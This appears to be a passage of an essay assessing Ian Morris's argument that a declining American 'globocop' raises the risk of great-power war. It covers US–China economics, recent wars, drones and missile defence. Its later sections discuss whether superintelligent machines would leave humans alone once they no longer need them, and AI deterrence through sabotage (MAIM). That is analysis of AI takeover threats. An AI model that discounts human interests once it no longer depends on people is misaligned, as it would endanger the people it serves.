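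Dominance may also cause wars. Monteiro pointed out in *Why Unipolarity Is Not Peaceful* that the United States had been at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War. He argued that when a dominant power withdraws from a region, it removes a restraint on conflict there, and when it stays, it tends to fight the weaker states that resist it. Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, found that American interventions became significantly more frequent after 1990. Morris can accept this because his forecast is about war between great powers, and the American wars were mostly against much weaker opponents. But he also argues more broadly that a globocop deters others from fighting, and that argument has to account for the wars the globocop starts.

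### The United States and China in 2026

In 2025 the United States produced about $30.8 trillion of goods and services and China about $19.6 trillion, at market exchange rates. Chinese output rose from 41 percent of American output in 2010 to 71 percent in 2020, then fell to 64 percent in 2025, partly because of higher American inflation and a strong dollar. At purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in China, the Chinese economy is already larger than the American one, by about a third on International Monetary Fund estimates. Purchasing power parity is the better guide to how many soldiers and ships a country can pay for at home, though market rates better reflect what it can buy abroad.

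China's industrial lead is clearer. The Claremont review puts its share of world manufacturing at 31 percent, more than the next three countries combined, and says that it has the world's largest navy. But forecasts in StatisticsTimes' *GDP Growth of China* (2026) show its growth slowing from 4.8 percent in 2025 to 3.4 percent in 2030. Morris said in 2019 that if China stagnated, other parts of East or South Asia would take its place. This may well be true of Asia's share of the world economy, but a group of separate and often mutually hostile countries would not challenge the United States the way one large state could.

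Morris's projections also cast some doubt on his dates. In the same 2019 lectures, he projected his social development index into the future. The index scores a society's energy use, organisation, war-making capacity and information technology. If the scores grow at twentieth-century rates, the East overtakes the West in 2103. He concluded that the United States would probably still be at the centre of the global order a generation after the lectures, and quite possibly after two. This seems to conflict with his earlier prediction that it would be losing control of that order by the 2040s. Both can be true if a state can remain at the centre while becoming too weak to deter a challenger, as he believes Britain did.

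Recent wars seem to be better evidence for Morris's argument. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's annual summary, *UCDP* (2026), lists eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. There were two in 2023 and, according to Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026), four in 2024. The eight include those between Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Syria. The program also counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state, another record, and about 244,600 deaths from organised violence, at least 94,700 of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

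Morris would expect wars between states to increase as a globocop weakens. But the programme counts a conflict once it has caused 25 battle deaths in a year, so a short border clash can add one to the total, and none of the four named conflicts set one great power directly against another. American economic and military strength also changed far too little between 2023 and 2025 to explain a fourfold increase. If the United States contributed to the increase, the more likely reason is that other governments changed their expectations of what it would do. In 2026 the United States itself fought alongside Israel in a war against Iran.

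Westad worries most that separate conflicts like these could combine, as he thinks the regional wars before 1914 did. He compares Russia to Austria-Hungary, a declining power tied to a rising neighbour. He also reports that many people in Beijing now see India much as Germans once saw Russia, as a neighbour that will be much stronger in a generation. Slezkine objected that recent wars have stayed remarkably separate. Russia and China did not join the war in Iran, and the fighting over Ukraine has remained largely within its borders. Westad replied that people said the same about the Balkan Wars and the Boer War. He is right that separate wars can contribute to a larger one, but he could give the same reply however long these wars stayed separate.

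### Unable to police, or unwilling

Morris mostly describes a globocop that runs out of strength, but a globocop can also stay strong and stop policing the world, which is closer to what happened in 2025 and 2026. In its National Security Strategy of late 2025, the Trump administration said the United States would no longer hold up the whole world order and gave priority to the Western Hemisphere, though it still promised to deter a war over Taiwan. Westad told the Stimson Center that the United States has much more international power than Britain ever had, and that the question is whether it has the political will to use it.

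Westad sees a British precedent for this too. In *Arne Westad on 'The Coming Storm'* (Feinberg, Westad and Patja, 2026), he said that Britain promoted free trade for much of the nineteenth century, then began to withdraw from the system it had built because other countries seemed to be gaining more from it. Joseph Chamberlain's campaign for British tariffs, which began in 1903, is the obvious parallel with American trade policy now.

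Rivals may respond the same way to a globocop that will not act as to one that cannot. *'Empire's Tolling Bell'* (Ignatieff, 2026) describes a report from an institute at Renmin University in Beijing that thanks Donald Trump for speeding America's decline. Ignatieff thinks the institute would not have published it without official support. If the Chinese government believed that Trump was speeding America's decline, it might decide that a blockade or invasion of Taiwan was worth the risk, even if the belief was wrong. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xi Jinping urged him to help avoid the Thucydides trap, and on the flight home Trump said he was having second thoughts about sending arms to Taiwan.

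The distinction matters for the forecast. Economic decline is slow, so Morris could extend a trend and place the danger around the 2040s. But a president can abandon a commitment in a week, and a successor can try to restore it, so the danger could arrive much earlier than Morris expected, or fade while China continues to grow.

### Whether holding on could provoke the war

Morris advises preserving an order policed by a competent United States for as long as possible. One objection is that the attempt could cause the war he fears. The National Interest's *China and America* argues that before 1914 a "perception spiral" made the British see Germany as implacably hostile, which helps explain why Britain could not accommodate it. The article predicts that the United States will refuse China equal status for similar reasons.

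Westad shares some of this concern. He told Feinberg that average family income in China is still only a seventh to a sixth of the American level, so ordinary Chinese people expect much more growth. He thinks the real trouble will start if they conclude that the United States will always try to prevent it, as many Germans concluded about Britain. But he disagrees with Slezkine, who argued that a predictable American withdrawal to more defensible positions would be safer than trying to hold positions the country cannot sustain. Westad accepts that the United States may do less in the long run, but he objects to a quick withdrawal because sudden doubt about American alliances in East Asia could tempt China to use force.

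The history of 1914 can support opposite policies on Taiwan. If German leaders went to war because they expected Britain to stay out, a clear British promise to defend France might have stopped them, and the United States should be equally clear about Taiwan. If they went to war because they felt their enemies closing in, the same promise might have made them attack sooner. Westad wants both firm American commitments in East Asia and more room for China to grow into a leading regional role. These aims are hardest to combine in Taiwan's case, because the Chinese government regards the island as part of China and American protection of it as an attempt to hold China back.

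## New technology as a cause of the danger and as a way out

Morris does not believe that American power can last forever, so preserving it can only delay its end. He hopes the delay will be long enough for technology to make war pointless. But he also expects technology to make America's decline more dangerous than Britain's was, and he places both developments around the middle of this century.

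### How new weapons can shrink a lead

The dominant state usually has the largest stock of existing weapons. A revolution in military affairs, meaning a linked change in weapons, organisation and tactics, can make much of that stock obsolete. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, outclassed every older battleship, including Britain's own. Germany could then compete by building the new class of ship instead of matching decades of British construction.

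In his 2012 paper, Morris argued that expensive new weapons were unsettling the British order by the 1870s, while other governments were learning to conscript more men and mobilise them faster. He wrote that the United States had such a large lead in high-tech warfare that no state dared to challenge it, but that Britain had once held a similar lead.

The British example is weaker at sea than it looks. Dreadnoughts cost Britain a great deal of money, but it built them faster than Germany did and still had the larger fleet in 1914. The changes on land probably mattered more. Railways and conscription gave the continental powers armies of millions, and Britain had no comparable army.

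### How the forecasts have fared

Morris put dates on several of his predictions about weapons, so they can be compared with what happened.

| Forecast | Made in | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic weapons will probably dominate advanced warfare by 2020 | 2012 | Roughly right about drones, but a few years early |
| Nanoscale and genetic weapons will probably do the same by 2020 | 2012 | Wrong |
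| Anti-missile systems may have ended old-style "nuclear bullying" by 2020 | 2012 | Wrong |
| Robots will begin to take over the fighting in the 2040s | 2014 | Began about twenty years early |
| Wealthy countries will have fully robotic weapon systems by the 2040s | 2014, citing "many experts" | Still open |

The best evidence about drones comes from Ukraine. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute in London, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds (2025) estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which pilots steer using video from an onboard camera, never reached their targets.

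Most of these drones still need a pilot. Jamming can cut the radio link, so both armies have added software that lets some drones fly the last stretch by themselves towards a target the pilot has chosen. These drones are well short of the fully robotic systems Morris described in 2014, which would remove the need to risk human lives on the battlefield. Infantry still hold the ground in Ukraine and are still dying in very large numbers.

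Morris expected wealthy countries to lead the change, but Ukraine and Iran did much of the early work. In December 2025 the American military deployed a squadron of cheap attack drones to the Middle East. The drones were modelled on the Shahed, a weapon developed by Iran, a much poorer country, and the United States used them against Iran in 2026.

Expensive weapons favour rich states, while cheap ones let weaker states do serious damage. This is a variation on Fukuyama's point that nomads could master the horse but only complex societies could master the gun. A small team can build and fly a drone, but an army that uses millions of them needs factories for motors, batteries and magnets, and China has more of these factories than any other country. Drones may therefore reduce America's advantage both by helping small countries defend themselves and by helping China in a long war.

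Drones have arrived early. If they count as the beginning of a revolution in military affairs, the combination of new weapons and a weakening globocop that Morris fears could come well before the 2040s.

### Missile defence and nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after a first strike. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and its rival can shoot down 20. If the country fires all of them, 80 get through. But if the rival attacks first and destroys 80 on the ground, its defences can stop the remaining 20. A defence that is almost useless against a full attack can therefore make striking first look survivable, which gives both governments a reason to act quickly in a crisis.

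In 2012 Morris thought missile defence might soon upset the nuclear balance by undermining the old kind of nuclear threat. In 2014 he credited it, together with American guarantees, with keeping order in what the political scientist Paul Bracken calls the Second Nuclear Age. More states now have nuclear weapons than in the Cold War, but their arsenals are smaller and they have few agreed rules. Small arsenals are easier to destroy in one strike, so Morris fears that pre-emptive attacks could start to make sense if American guarantees lose credibility. He thinks a third world war would probably begin with a regional nuclear war in Asia that draws in everyone else. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The upside of war* (2014) reports that he considers this more likely than a Pearl Harbor in space or cyberspace.

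Defences are still far too weak to stop a large attack. In a 2025 report, the American Physical Society estimated that trying to stop ten solid-fuel missiles launched in quick succession would take about 16,000 interceptors in orbit. Nuclear bullying is not obsolete either, since Russia's nuclear threats have helped to keep NATO troops out of Ukraine.

A missile defence can destabilise even before it works, because rivals plan for what it might later be able to do. In 2025 President Trump announced a national missile shield called Golden Dome. The same year, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had at least 600 nuclear warheads and was adding about 100 a year. Chinese strategists have long cited American missile defence as one reason to want a larger nuclear force.

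Cheap drones are another threat to nuclear forces, one that Morris did not foresee. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 of them into Russia in trucks and attacked bombers at several air bases. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. Russia could still retaliate with its land-based missiles and submarines, so the attack did not threaten its deterrent as a whole. A similar attack would be more dangerous to a country that relied mainly on aircraft to deliver its nuclear weapons.

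Automation could also remove human judgment, a safeguard that matters in Morris's own account. In September 1983 Soviet computers reported that American missiles were on their way and rated the warning highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, trusted his instincts over the computers and reported that it was a false alarm. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. But a human with only a few minutes to check a machine's warning may not provide much protection.

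### Short, catastrophic or irrelevant battle

In 2019 Morris presented the Australian Army with three possible futures for battle. One came from George Friedman, founder of the forecasting company Stratfor, who expects short wars between largely autonomous forces. Friedman thinks that whoever wins in space and cyberspace will also win on the ground, and that the loser will negotiate because its people have no defence left.

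Morris thought this was too optimistic. Chariots, medieval cavalry and modern air forces all gave one side that kind of superiority, and the winners often went on to massacre people who could no longer defend themselves. He thought it more likely that cyber, robotic, chemical and nuclear attacks would be combined in a war bloodier than the two world wars. In his remaining scenario, nuclear weapons keep great powers from seeking a decisive battle, and new technology mainly gives them more ways to put pressure on one another.

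The war in Ukraine does not fit any of these well. It has been neither short nor decisive, and battle has not become irrelevant. Morris had also cited the Russian army's move from armoured divisions to smaller, more flexible units as a sign of how battle would change, but after 2022 Russia went back to massed infantry and artillery and began to rebuild its divisions. The war is not between two great powers, however, so it is weak evidence about how the United States and China would fight.

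### The computerisation of everything

In his book, Morris proposes "the computerisation of everything" as the way out. He hopes for people whose brains have been altered by drugs, genes or electronics, and for a "Pax Technologica" to replace the Pax Americana. In 2019 he went further and imagined all human intelligence uploaded and merged into a single superorganism, with trillions of times the thinking power of everyone alive. He pointed to pacemakers, edited genomes and an experiment that sent brain signals from rats in Brazil to rats in North Carolina. If human minds merged, they would presumably have few separate interests to fight over.

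The United States would have to keep the peace until this change was complete, and Morris's sources give very different dates for it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, on whom he relies heavily, expects humans and machines to merge around 2045, about when Morris expects the United States to lose control. Morris's own index of social development reaches the level he associates with such a transformation only in 2103, more than fifty years after that loss of control.

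Faster progress would not clearly help, because the same advances in computing also improve weapons. The transition might be most dangerous halfway through, when one country was close to an overwhelming advantage and its rivals knew it.

It also seems reckless to rely on futurists to prevent a third world war. Science fiction has often been wrong about the future, though it has sometimes been right. In 2014 a democratic China might have looked like a better hope for peace than a transformation of the human species. Since then computing has advanced much faster than Chinese democracy, so Morris was right to take the technology seriously. But rapid progress in AI is not evidence that the result will be peaceful.

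### The projection to 5,000 points

Morris's index has four components, each worth up to 250 points in 2000, and uses the size of the largest city as a measure of organisation. The Western score rose from about 4 points at the end of the ice age to about 900 in 2000. In his projection, the Eastern and Western scores meet in 2103 at about 5,000 points. Morris concludes that this century would then bring four times as much change as the previous 15,000 years.

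He calls this a linear projection, but it cannot mean adding the same number of points each century. The score in 2000 was only 900, so that method could at most double it to 1,800. To reach 5,000, the score has to grow at a constant rate of about 1.7 percent a year. If it grew at half that rate, it would reach only about 2,100, less than half the predicted level.

The historian Kenneth Pomeranz (2011) found deeper problems with the index in *How Big Should Historians Think?*, his review of the earlier book in which Morris introduced it. He pointed out that energy use accounts for 75 to 90 percent of most scores before the industrial revolution, while information technology and war-making together add less than two points as late as 1770. For most of history the index mainly measures how much energy a society used, so past scores are a poor guide to a future that depends on computing.

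The total also becomes hard to interpret at 5,000 points. The top score for each component in 2000 was 250, so the average component would have to reach 1,250. Morris accepts that this implies cities of more than 100 million people. But a society of networked minds would have little need for such cities. Information technology could score far above his projection while the other components did not rise.

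Morris admits that steady growth for another century is unlikely. He thinks each way of life has a "hard ceiling", and that societies which fail to break through it stagnate and then decline. The next ceiling might be just above 1,000 points, where mass migration, disease, state failure, famine and climate change could cause a collapse in a world with nuclear weapons. Pomeranz considers the idea plausible but unproven, because the clearest ceiling, at about 43 points, rests on two cases, Rome and Song China. He also doubts that a society at its ceiling must either break through or collapse, since better policies might keep it fairly comfortable there for a long time.

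Pomeranz also pointed out that billions of people live in countries far poorer than either Morris's East or his West, and he saw no sign that they would fully share in a merger of humans and machines. If only some people join the superorganism, it does not remove conflict between them and everyone else.

### Whether machines would need people

In 2023 Morris discussed AI on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, with its head of research, Rob Wiblin. By then he doubted that humans and machines would merge, because a machine intelligence might not want to share itself with us. Wiblin agreed and compared merging to building an aeroplane by attaching birds to it. This changes the argument for peace, because if machines remain separate from people and become much more capable, peace depends on what the machines want.

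Morris found it hard to imagine that superintelligent machines would want violence. They don't eat, and although they need a great deal of energy, he expected them to find new sources of it. Humans fight mostly over reputation, status and sex, which machines may not care about. Violence has also declined among humans because people now lose more by it than they gain. Morris said he would be foolish to settle an argument with a student by hitting him with a rock, and he thought a far more intelligent being would see even more clearly that such violence is foolish.

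Wiblin replied that the calculation depends on whether the people in charge need everyone else. A modern government needs a productive population to tax, but a ruler who lives off oil mainly needs an army that can hold the oil fields. He expected machines to develop as they had in chess, where a human and a computer together briefly played better than a computer alone, until the human only added mistakes. He asked why machines would keep trading peacefully with humans once the same was true of production in general, since humans would want a large share of the world's resources and contribute nothing.

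Morris's own theory gives a reason to doubt his optimism. A stationary bandit protects farmers because he can tax them. If a farmer produces output *y* and the ruler takes a share *t*, the ruler gains *ty* by keeping the farmer alive, and protecting him is profitable as long as *ty* exceeds the cost. When machines do all the work, *y* falls to almost nothing. The ruler might still be strong enough to prevent every murder, but he would no longer have a financial reason to do so.

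Morris answered that superintelligent machines would be so powerful that humans would be insane to fight them, just as citizens would be insane to fight a modern state. This explains why humans would not attack the machines, but not why the machines would leave humans alone. In his theory, fear restrains subjects, but a ruler holds back because he has an interest in their work.

An analogy that Morris borrowed from his Stanford colleague Matt Lowenstein supports Wiblin's side. After people domesticated horses, the horse population grew enormously because horses were useful. It fell by more than 90 percent when engines replaced them in the twentieth century. The analogy suggests that those who depend on a more powerful species can do very badly once it stops needing them. It gives no reason to expect a violent takeover, because people did not wage war on horses.

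Modern states protect many people who produce nothing, including children, pensioners and the severely disabled, because voters care about them and many of them can vote. Machines that had learned to value humans might protect them for a similar reason. Wiblin hoped for something close to this, and thought people might design machines to share human preferences or to dislike violence. Morris was sceptical that such rules would constrain a mind far cleverer than the people who wrote them. He therefore relies on the machines' self-interest, the part of his argument that Wiblin's objection weakens most.

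The same problem could arise earlier with human rulers. A government with robotic soldiers and automated factories would need fewer loyal troops and fewer taxpayers, so it would have less reason to keep its citizens safe and content.

### AI as a reason to attack

Recent work on AI and national security is mostly about the years before any such machines exist. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd listed five ways that AI as capable as humans at most tasks could threaten security. It might give one country a decisive "wonder weapon", shift the balance of power more gradually, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, act as an independent agent, or make the world unstable as countries compete for it.

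Their account of instability resembles Morris's account of 1914. They argue that governments will respond to their beliefs about what a rival's AI can do and what the rival intends, as well as to the AI's real abilities. A government that wrongly believed its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage could therefore strike, because war would no longer seem, in Morris's terms, its worst option.

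In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think this fear could keep the peace. They describe a condition called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any country that bids for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. Knowing this, each government would hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and make the United States less dependent on chips from Taiwan.

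Morris's globocop keeps the peace by being much stronger than its rivals, whereas MAIM works only while every major power remains vulnerable. If MAIM is right, China would try to stop the United States from using AI to make its dominance permanent. Following Morris's advice to preserve American primacy until technology makes war obsolete could then provoke an attack just before that point was reached.

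Several critics doubt that MAIM would be stable. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a country threatens to attack first, to stop a rival's AI project. The target might treat the sabotage as an act of war. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that governments may be unable to see how close their rivals are. Satellites can find a large data centre but not a better algorithm inside it. A government could therefore miss a breakthrough, or attack a rival that had not made one.

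### The size of the American lead

The globocop theory requires a lead so large that challengers can see they would lose. The American lead in AI is much smaller. The best Chinese models are only some months behind the best publicly available American ones. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

A few months is much less than the years Germany needed to build a fleet. But the comparison of models covers only released ones, and American companies have stronger ones in-house. Benchmarks are also a poor measure of military strength, which depends on chips, data centres, factories and how well an army uses what it has. The United States may be further ahead in some of these than in models, though it is behind China in manufacturing.

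A short lead could also become more valuable as AI takes over more of the research that improves AI. If progress became fast enough, a lead of a few months might let a country build the kind of wonder weapon that Mitre and Predd describe. Such a lead would deter rivals less reliably than Britain's navy did, because neither side could be sure how much of an advantage it gave. The Chinese government might reasonably hope to catch up within months, or fear that it never would.

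Open-weight models also spread well beyond the two rivals. Britain could keep most countries from building a serious navy because navies cost so much, but any government with enough computers can now run a model close to the best in the world. Once a company has published the weights, the American government has no practical way to take them back.
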